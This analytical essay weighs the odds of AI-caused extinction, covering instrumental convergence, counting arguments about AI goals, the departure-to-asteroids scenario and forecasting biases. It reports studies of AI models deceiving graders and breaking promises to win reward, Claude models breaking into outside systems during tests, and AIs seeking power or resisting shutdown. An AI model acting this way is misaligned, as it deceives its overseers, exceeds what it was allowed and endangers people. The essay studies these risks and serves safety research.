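The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension than participants had expected. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters predicted that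 an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This counts against the sceptics' views on timing, which were a large part of their case. It is much weaker evidence about AIs' future goals, since someone can badly misjudge how AI will do on a mathematics test and still be right that an AI would have no interest in hunting down villagers.

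The tournament's follow-up survey gives some idea of how much the forecasts depended on when advanced AI arrives. Participants estimated the risk assuming that by 2070 cheap AI could do any work that humans do, or had changed the world as profoundly as that would. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. By the group's own estimates, a superforecaster who now expects such AI well before 2070 should think extinction about four times as likely as they did in 2022, but that would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption.

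## How common are harmless goals among those an AI might have?

The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed about how many of an AI's possible goals human extinction would serve, and both argued by counting goals. A hopeful person counts very few goals that require killing people and concludes that an escaped AI would probably leave us alone, while a worried person counts very few that include keeping people alive and concludes that it would probably kill us.

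Both can be right about the numbers. Suppose an AI might have any one of these goals:

- work on pure mathematics
- feel content
- satisfy its curiosity about humans
- make paperclips
- keep people alive and free

None of the listed goals is to kill people, and only one is to keep them alive. Curiosity about humans requires some of them to survive, at least for a while. Most of the goals have nothing to do with people, so a hopeful person and a worried person could agree about every item and still disagree about the danger. The danger depends on how an AI with such a goal would treat the people living on Earth.

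Suppose they also agree that only the paperclip goal leads to extinction. If they spread probability evenly over the five goals on the list, the chance of extinction is 20%. But this estimate depends on how the goals are divided, even if the AI stays the same. Replacing "make paperclips" with a hundred goals, one for each kind of small metal object, would give a list of 104 goals, 100 of them deadly, and raise the chance of extinction to 96%. Splitting pure mathematics into a hundred separate problems instead would lower it to just under 1%.

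Treating every possibility as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any of them is known as the principle of indifference. It looks neutral, but somebody has to decide what counts as one possibility. Using a continuous scale doesn't help. Suppose you know only that an AI wants somewhere between one kilowatt of power and the whole output of the Sun, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If it wants less than 1,000 terawatts, or 10¹⁵ watts, it could stay on Earth and warm the planet directly by less than a degree. If every number of watts is equally likely, the chance that it wants so little is

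$$\frac{10^{15}}{3.8\times10^{26}} \approx 2.6\times10^{-12}$$

or about one in 400 billion. If every tenfold increase is equally likely, the chance is

$$\frac{15-3}{26.6-3} \approx 51\%$$

Both calculations start from the same ignorance about the AI.

### Why an AI with an unrelated goal might still want Earth

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer if people destroyed it or changed its goal, and more if it had more resources. It therefore has a reason to prevent both of those outcomes and to acquire resources.

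Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. He avoids the word "drive" because an AI needn't feel any urge to pursue them. Filing a tax return helps people with most of their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

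Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If he is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent AI would be kind, or even curious.

Bostrom thinks the reasons to gain resources would be very strong for an AI with no rivals. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, it pays for one launch and gets a large part of the universe. That would be worth doing even if each extra star were worth far less to it than the one before. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of space for computers to plan with and for defences around the planet. (He allows that expansion may not pay for an AI without this technology, or for one whose competitors got there first.)

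The departure scenario therefore needs instrumental convergence to be true of the asteroids and false of Earth.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Whether a goal calls for unlimited resources depends surprisingly little on its subject. Each of the goals that people commonly imagine has a modest version and a greedy one:

| Goal | A version with an end | A version that always rewards more resources |
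|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Prove one theorem | Calculate as many digits of pi as possible |
| Contentment | Reach a fixed level of contentment | Stay content for as long as possible |
| Curiosity about humans | Read everything people have written | Simulate every life a human could have |
| Paperclips | Make 32 | Make as many as possible |

Gus, a sceptic in the 2023 study, offered pure mathematics as an example of a harmless interest. Bostrom uses almost the same example as a warning. There is always another digit of pi, and more computers will find more digits. If an AI that wanted only those digits expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he writes, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Proving one theorem is much safer, because the work ends when the AI finds a proof. (If the statement has no proof, though, the search might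 never end.)

Noah Smith hopes that an AI allowed to change its own desires would become a "harmless stoner". In the passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced, he imagines it reaching a "bliss point", a state in which it wants nothing more. Economists usually assume that people never reach this state because there is always some slightly different bundle of goods they would prefer. Smith thinks humanity is already moving towards bliss, because people in rich societies have stopped buying ever more goods and spend more on services.

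It isn't clear that an AI would accept the offer. An AI that wants paperclips would have a reason to refuse, because it would expect to make none once it was content. It would accept only if it cared more about being satisfied than about the paperclips. A contented AI might also want to stay content, which would give it reason to stop people from switching it off and perhaps to build defences.

An AI that is curious about humans has a reason to keep some of them, but not to leave them alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The AI gives every living person several tumours, because using everyone as a test subject is the fastest way to test its drugs.

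Paperclips are the standard example of a greedy goal, but Bostrom argues that even an AI that wanted exactly 32 of them might never stop acquiring resources. It could count them again to make sure there were 32, and then check that it had counted correctly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake, and each check halves whatever chance is left. The $n$th check then improves its chance of success by

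$$\frac{0.01}{2^n}$$

This shrinks very fast but never reaches zero, so an AI that cared about nothing else would keep checking and would seek more resources to do so.

Bostrom adds the important condition that the checks must have no downside that matters to the AI. If each one reduced the AI's utility by just a millionth of what the paperclips were worth, it would stop after thirteen. So a limited goal can be safe if the AI also minds effort or delay a little. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or take your atoms first, because that would delay the milk.

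### Critics of instrumental convergence

Gallow thinks Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will do something because it would be useful to the agent. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

To test the thesis he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A function $D$ gives every possible world $W$ a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

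$$EU(A) = \sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of getting world $W$ if Sia does $A$. Sia does whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow then picks Sia's desires at random, in such a way that no world has a better prospect of pleasing it than any other, and learning how much it likes one world tells you nothing about how much it likes the next.

Given any two acts in a single decision, such as seizing the world's power stations and doing nothing, a Sia like this is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds only three general tendencies. Sia leans towards acts with more predictable results, keeping its present desires, and acts that may give it more choices later.

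Sia's tendency to keep its options open can be strong. Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and it can take only one. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one better than all the other nine, so it waits nine times out of ten. Gallow doubts that an AI would have more options with humans out of the way, since having other agents around tends to force more decisions on it. Keeping options open is also different from staying alive. If playing safe ends the game, and surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another decision, Sia will probably play the roulette.

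He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's later claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Sia may be more likely to choose one action than the alternatives and still be unlikely to choose it. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion will say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they will seldom say either.

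This is a good correction to the idea that instrumental convergence follows from logic alone. But resources are valuable for what they let an agent do later, so the results about single decisions leave out most of the reason for wanting them. Gallow's random desires are also strange. Sia might love a world with 4,000,017 paperclips and hate one with 4,000,018, since its feelings about one imply nothing about the other. Nearly all possible sets of desires are patternless like this, and an agent with one of them would have little general use for metal or energy.

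Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* counts differently. It treats a strategy as convergent if the strategy suits most goals that have a *compact description*, such as making paperclips or keeping a single button pressed. Resources do help with most goals of that kind, even the button, because an AI could always guard it better. Gallow and Arbital disagree partly because they are counting over different lists, and neither list comes from looking at what training produces. (Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. He sets the point aside for the sake of argument.)

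Thorstad objects that an AI could find power useful without pursuing it to an extreme. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone who predicts the end of humanity because power is useful must also show that AIs would pursue power so far that humans permanently lost theirs. Showing that an AI is misaligned isn't enough, because an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't kill anyone. This matters for counting arguments because it is much easier to believe that most possible goals aren't quite what we wanted than that most of them would kill us.

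But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples, and people disagree about whether an escaped AI would have any. He is optimistic because language models understand morality quite well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible reasons. That shows it knew the right answer, but not that it would act on it when something else was at stake.

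In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim might not predict much, because you often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that humans have permanently lost control of is close to being such an agent, so the critics' doubts are weakest for the kind of AI that the departure scenario assumes.

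### What training selects

Developers train an AI, and training heavily favours some results over others, so the AI's goal is not chosen at random. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that this defeats counting arguments for scheming, which means behaving well in training while secretly planning to pursue some other goal later. People who expect scheming often make a counting argument that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific one.

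Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Networks trained like this learn to add, but if you reasoned by counting, you would expect the network to memorise its 992 examples and fail at everything else. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get nearly every new sum wrong.

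Other researchers deliberately made networks that memorise without learning. These networks got nearly everything right on their training data but did little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to them but ended at a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data, so training doesn't choose at random among all the networks that fit the examples. Belrose and Pope put the chance that AIs will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

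They also doubt that an AI has a goal in the way counting arguments require, as a separate part that could be swapped for a different goal. They think it has a large collection of habits that different situations set off, and that people use the word "goal" to summarise them. If so, goals are the wrong thing to count.

Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted only a crude way of counting. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so counting settings instead of rules favors addition, which matches what the experiments found. These commenters thought that most goals would still be unwanted under any reasonable way of counting. One added that goals differ from sums because an AI that understands its situation can give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so the answers don't reveal that goal.

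Another commenter asked why this reasoning didn't also rule out the image classifiers and chatbots that companies sell. He pointed to an AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. The researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, although countless other wrong rules would also have fitted those levels.

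The coin experiment is encouraging for behaviour that developers can test and correct. But they can't use trial and error to teach an AI in charge of the Solar System to leave Earth intact, because one failure would destroy the planet. The addition experiment has the same limitation, since the new sums were very similar to the old ones.

If Belrose and Pope are right, counting possible goals can't show that a trained AI is dangerous, but the fact that few possible goals require killing people is no evidence that it is harmless either. Their case also mainly concerns whether an AI would try to escape. In the departure scenario, the AI has already escaped, so its training has probably gone wrong somewhere, and we can infer little about what it would want from how well training usually works.

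### What current models pursue

Experiments on real models give some idea of what goals training can produce. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model might learn to pursue the goals its developers intended, or it might learn to pursue high scores. These are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

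Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained copies of it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task.

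The team tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Version of the model | Believed the grader wanted the task finished | Believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports gave a similar pattern. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership regarded any lie as a serious failure, concluded that an honest answer would fail the tests, and described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. So a model can know what its overseers want and still do something else. This is a reason not to rely on GPT-4o's good answer about the tumours.

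It is much harder to say what a model like this would want after escaping. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, but their test can't be used to distinguish the two. They also point out that the grader's approval is no longer defined once there is no grader. A model that wanted approval for its own sake might take over its grader, give itself full marks and lose interest in everything else, like Noah Smith's stoner, or it might work forever to stop anyone from taking the grader back. Most of the tests were also short programming tasks, and the evidence of a trend comes from a single training run.

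Anthropic's recent accidents are a different kind of evidence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic announced a fourth case in September, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that a search of 481 million transcripts found no others. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. METR agreed to investigate independently.

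(These cases are slightly awkward for Matolcsi's plan to protect humanity by making AIs wonder whether they are in a simulation. The models had been told that they were in one, and it didn't make them careful. But nobody had offered them planets for being careful.)

The incidents look like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since access to other people's computers is useful to a model trying to complete a hacking exercise. But a hacking exercise ends, so the incidents don't show whether a model would keep collecting computers after finishing, which is the difference between wanting 32 paperclips and wanting as many as possible. A better test would be to give an agent a small task, far more money and computing power than the task needs, and no instruction to stop, then see what it does after finishing. Even if the agent stopped every time, that might be because it was trained only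 on tasks that end. Companies also want AIs for open-ended work, such as increasing their profits, and an AI trained on that could learn to want more of something without limit.

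## How much should one harmless scenario change a risk estimate?

Nobody knows what share of escaped AIs would leave Earth alone, but it is easy to work out how much any given share would matter. Take someone who sees a 20% chance of an AI takeover and thinks a takeover would lead to extinction nine times out of ten. (All the numbers in this example are illustrations.) This person puts the risk of extinction at

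$$0.2 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

Then they hear about the departure scenario, realise they had never considered it, and decide that one takeover in ten would go that way. They still allow a 10% chance that everyone dies in it, perhaps because the AI's factories overheat the planet before it moves them into space. They think all other takeovers are as deadly as before. Their new estimate is

$$0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.2 \times 0.82 = 16.4\%$$

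So the estimate falls by 1.6 percentage points. It falls further if departures are more common:

| Share of takeovers in which the AI departs | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 1% | 17.8% |
| 10% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.6% |

Departures would have to make up 56% of takeovers to halve the original estimate. If someone starts at 18% and then decides extinction is very unlikely only because an AI might prefer the asteroid belt, they are assuming that nearly all escaped AIs would go there, which is a much stronger claim than that one might.

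### Scenarios the estimate already includes

The original 90% left a 10% chance that a takeover would not kill everyone. If the person meant that 10% to cover every harmless outcome, including AIs that leave, they had already counted the departure scenario. Describing it in detail does not change the estimate, so the risk is still 18%.

Can they also believe that a tenth of takeovers end in departure? They can, but then the remaining takeovers have to be deadlier than 90% to keep the average where it was:

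$$\frac{0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9} \approx 98.9\%$$

If that seems too high to them, they have to change one of their numbers, but it could be either the 10% for departure or the 90% for extinction.

The estimate also depends on which outcomes departure replaces. The calculation that gave 16.4% took departure's probability evenly from all takeovers. Suppose instead that the person had expected any survivors to live in reserves under the AI's control, and now thinks the AI would depart and leave those people behind. Departure then replaces only outcomes in which everybody lived. The estimate goes *up*, to 18.2%, because departure is not entirely safe.

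Yudkowsky and Soares have replied several times to the idea of an AI that leaves Earth, so hearing it again gives them no reason to lower their estimate. They would need a new reason to think such an AI is more likely than they supposed. But someone who arrived at 90% by reading one vivid story about an AI that covers the prairies with factories, and who never asked what else might happen, should probably lower their estimate a bit.

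People seldom write down what their estimates include. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tool that could help. It lays out the ways AI might threaten humanity as a tree. Users set their own probability for each branch and can see how much their total depends on it.

### After the AI leaves, people can build another

If an AI left for the asteroids, the companies that built it would still exist. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine very intelligent AIs that leave Earth immediately and harm nobody. They expect the labs to "get back to work" on AIs that people can use. Yudkowsky said much the same about his hypothetical AI that runs off into the woods with a solar panel.

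Departure may therefore only postpone the danger. As another illustration, suppose that each powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 30% chance of bringing lasting safety (perhaps by helping people to prevent any dangerous successor), and a 50% chance of leaving. Whenever one leaves, people build the next. The chance that this eventually ends in catastrophe is

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.3} = 40\%$$

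The total reaches 30% with the second AI and 35% with the third, and gets very close to 40% after a few more. The 50% chance of leaving doesn't affect this eventual total. If 80% of AIs left and the others kept the same two-to-three ratio of catastrophe to safety, the first AI would cause a catastrophe only 8% of the time, but the eventual chance would still be 40%. People would build five AIs on average, instead of two, to get one that didn't leave.

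Departure can still reduce the risk. Suppose the AIs that leave would otherwise have caused a catastrophe, so that without departure the chance of catastrophe would be 70%. Departure then lowers it to 40%, because humanity gets another try. But someone who looked only at the first AI would put it at 20%.

The calculation assumes that each AI has the same three probabilities, whatever happened before, and that people keep building AIs until one brings catastrophe or lasting safety. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. For instance, a forecast that ends in 2100 might cover only two such AIs, which would make the figure 30%.

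People might learn from an AI that left. If each new AI were half as likely as the last to cause a catastrophe, and correspondingly more likely to bring lasting safety, the eventual chance of catastrophe would be about 27%. People might also ban further attempts. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the most plausible routes to a ban, especially if the accident is large, an AI clearly caused it, and no small change to the AI would have prevented it. An AI would clearly have caused its own departure, but the departure might kill nobody, and the company would surely promise to train the next AI to stay. A ban would also have to last. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but they point out that no such lesson has yet held for a thousand years.

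Their example may understate the chance of a ban, because the AI in it slips away and takes almost nothing. An AI that first seized factories and launch sites would frighten people much more.

A later AI might be more dangerous than the first. It would probably be more capable, and it might find the asteroids already taken, which would make Earth more attractive to it. Or the AI that left might have posted guards on Earth to stop anyone from building a rival. No later AI would then be built, and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 20%, but people would live under permanent supervision.

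### Keeping the Earth and losing the universe

Whether those supervised people have suffered a catastrophe depends on the definition. The forecasting studies would count them as survivors. Ord is concerned with humanity's long-term potential, much of which lies in space. If an AI permanently takes the rest of the universe, humanity may keep a pleasant planet and still lose nearly all of that potential.

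Bostrom's best-known definition of existential catastrophe covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. The AI might itself be intelligent life that began on Earth. If it filled the galaxies with something worthwhile, as Schmidhuber expects, its departure might not be an existential catastrophe by this definition, though it would be if the AI filled them with paperclips.

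Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Everyone may die, or the population may stay drastically lower for thousands of years. People may lose their autonomy, so that they can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. Or they may lose only political control and still run their private lives much as they like. Cappelen and colleagues count the first three outcomes, but not the fourth, as failures to survive.

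| Definition of the bad outcome | Does departure count? |
|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: fewer than 5,000 survivors | No |
| 2023 study: extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | No, unless the survivors never recover |
| Cappelen and colleagues: extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | No, unless the AI's guards control people's lives |
| Ord: destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Yes, if humanity loses the rest of the universe for good |

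The choice can matter more than the scenario. If humanity loses the universe in every takeover, the person who began with a 20% estimate for takeover should also estimate a 20% chance of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, and the departure scenario doesn't lower it. In the example with repeated AIs, the first departure would already be the catastrophe, so the chance would be 70% instead of 40%.

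In some futures, people also survive but are miserable. Vredenburgh (2025) raised this possibility in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on the paper. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their definition does leave it out, but they doubted that competition for resources would lead there. They suggested that an AI with reason to push people down to subsistence would also have reason to push them below it. That is a fair point about an AI that stays, but one that left might ruin the climate as it went and have no interest in killing the survivors.

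### Four ways to survive powerful AI

*AI Survival Stories* begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises is false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways in which that could happen:

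- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some AIs do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat these as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese, and humanity is destroyed only if the danger finds a hole in every slice. To calculate the risk, they take the chance that each layer fails, supposing that all the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four together:

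$$P(\text{destruction}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that a technical plateau saves humanity, $p_2$ is the chance that a ban does so if there is no technical plateau, and so on. They try this out on several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
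| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does. These differences multiply across layers, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high as the optimist's.

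Vredenburgh describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save it. But the calculation is less pessimistic than that description suggests, because destruction requires four separate failures. Teshi called this kind of calculation "default-success".

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and to keep the total risk below 5%, this person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work:

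$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.75) = 5\%$$

They consider this a strong attitude, but many sceptics wouldn't. The sceptics in the 2023 study expected powerful AI by 2100 and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. The calculation shows what sceptics are committed to, but it can't show that they are wrong.

It also works only if people actually suppose that the earlier layers have failed, since a world that couldn't agree on a ban may be careless about alignment too. The same problem arose in the comments on *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer argued that even if things have a 90% chance of going wrong at each stage, they go wrong at every stage only 59% of the time. A commenter replied that the mistakes in those 90% predictions would be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, so that things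 going right at one stage meant they went right at every stage, the chance of everything going wrong would be 90%.

Another critic pointed out that there may be ways to survive that are not on the list, in which case the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle, but compared the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party. The friend could have some other reason, but most people who skip parties do so for one of the obvious ones. The comparison is a little generous, because we know from experience why people skip parties and have no such experience of how a species might survive superintelligence.

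### AIs that have no quarrel with people

The list already includes the departure scenario, because the paper uses "alignment" unusually broadly. An AI counts as aligned if it has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity, even if it doesn't want what its developers intended. The philosophers call this "AI indifference". Their examples are an AI absorbed in obscure mathematics, one that explores space and leaves humanity behind, and one with a goal that nobody has thought of yet.

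The moderate optimist's 50% for alignment should already include every AI that would leave, so adding departure as a fifth layer would count it twice. If the optimist had overlooked departure, and now thought it would save humanity one time in ten when the other four layers had failed, their risk estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5.6%. The pessimist's would fall from 65.6% to 59%. An extra layer of that strength reduces any estimate by a tenth of its value.

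Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifference will save humanity. They expect companies to train AIs to promote their owners' interests. Those owners are often in conflict with other people, so an AI may learn goals that put it in conflict with people too. Even an AI with no interest in humans would need scarce resources and might resist human control. If indifferent AIs appeared, companies would replace them with more useful ones, as in the example of the labs that get back to work.

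Cappelen and colleagues think some of these problems ease if the AI is so strong that people can't threaten it. It might rule the Earth and leave humanity in "a kind of wildlife refuge", using less than it could. They also consider the reverse of the departure scenario, in which the AI takes Earth and humans leave. People might settle on Mars, flee in spaceships, or find a planet that suits humans but breaks machines. Cappelen and colleagues wouldn't count it as survival if only a small population escaped and stayed small for thousands of years.

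Oversight would have to deal with any risk that AI's indifference doesn't remove. They are pessimistic about oversight too, because small risks add up over the few thousand years they have in mind. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about one in 28,000 every year.

### Does conflict lead to destruction?

Much of this depends on the claim that powerful AIs would come into conflict with people and that the conflict would destroy humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that the philosophers never establish this claim. He compares AIs to nation-states, which plan for the long term, favour some people over others, and often fight. That alone gives us little reason to expect states to destroy humanity. A persuasive case would have to describe how they might do it, for example by explaining what nuclear weapons can do and what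 the people in charge of them are like. Svarc wants a similar account of how conflict with AIs would lead to humanity's destruction.

Svarc makes the same complaint about instrumental convergence, much as Thorstad does. He says that showing power is useful to an AI isn't enough to show that it would kill humans. That conclusion needs the much stronger thesis that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be the AI's best option *even if it destroyed humanity*, given everything else the AI cares about. An AI with a complicated mixture of goals might want to defer to people, avoid violence or respect certain procedures.

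He responds to the claim that companies would replace indifferent AIs by saying that companies have a much stronger incentive not to build AIs that want to destroy humanity. That is true, but an incentive doesn't guarantee success. In the example, an AI flies off to the asteroid belt even though no company would want that.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that conflict need not end in destruction. But they point out that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only when each side can seriously harm the other, and people may have no way to harm a far stronger AI. They add that over thousands of years, nation-states themselves might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

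The reply about deterrence explains why people couldn't stop an AI that wanted to destroy them, but not why it would want to, which was Svarc's question. The discussion of power comes closer to an answer. If companies keep deleting AIs, replacing them with better models and taking the proceeds of the AIs' work, an AI that wants to survive has a reason to act against people. It would also have a reason to get as far away from them as possible, so the same treatment could lead to war or to the AI leaving.

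Cappelen and colleagues also say that they meant only to give reasons for lowering the probability of alignment, not to prove that it would fail. Even modest changes to that probability can matter in their calculation. If someone gives each of the other three layers a 50% chance of working, their estimate of the risk of destruction would be 1.25% with 90% confidence in alignment, about 3% with 75% confidence, and 6.25% with 50% confidence.

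## Does imagining a scenario make it seem more likely than it is?

People get the numbers for a calculation like that of Cappelen and colleagues largely by imagining what an AI might do and judging how plausible it seems. Psychologists have studied this way of estimating since the 1970s, mostly with questions about floods, elections and cars that won't start. It goes wrong in fairly predictable ways, most of which can make either extinction or departure look too likely.

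### Adding a cause to the story

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They published the results the next year in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations between the two superpowers.

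The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension, which might also happen for some other reason. But the forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high. Two similar questions, one of them put to 245 Canadian students, gave smaller differences in the same direction:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
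|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause occurred, and that this higher number raises their answer. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, so that the age explained nothing, only 29% made the mistake.

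Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might find by likelihood. When no motive was given, 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the description added that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the action well, seems fairly likely, and isn't the first thing people would think of.

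The resources of the asteroid belt fit that description well. They would explain why an AI left Earth, it's easy to believe an AI would want them, and many people have never considered them. Soares's suggestion that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival fits it too. A reader makes the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul if they find "an AI leaves for the asteroids because of the metal" more likely than "an AI leaves", or "an AI kills everyone because it fears a rival" more likely than "an AI kills everyone".

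One possible defence of the forecasters is that they hadn't thought of Poland until they read the question, and then saw that a break in relations was more likely than they had supposed. In that case, the 0.14% estimate was too low. Someone who has never considered that an AI might leave could likewise be right to raise their estimate after reading about it. This would justify a higher estimate for departure in general, but not one that keeps rising as details such as a launch site, a date and a name for the AI are added.

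Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate its probability. They noted that people tend to overrate a plan made of likely steps. If a plan has ten steps and each is 93% likely to work, it will fail slightly more often than it succeeds, although no single step looks doubtful. An AI's plan to kill everyone can seem convincing for this reason, and so can its plan to move to the asteroids without harming anybody.

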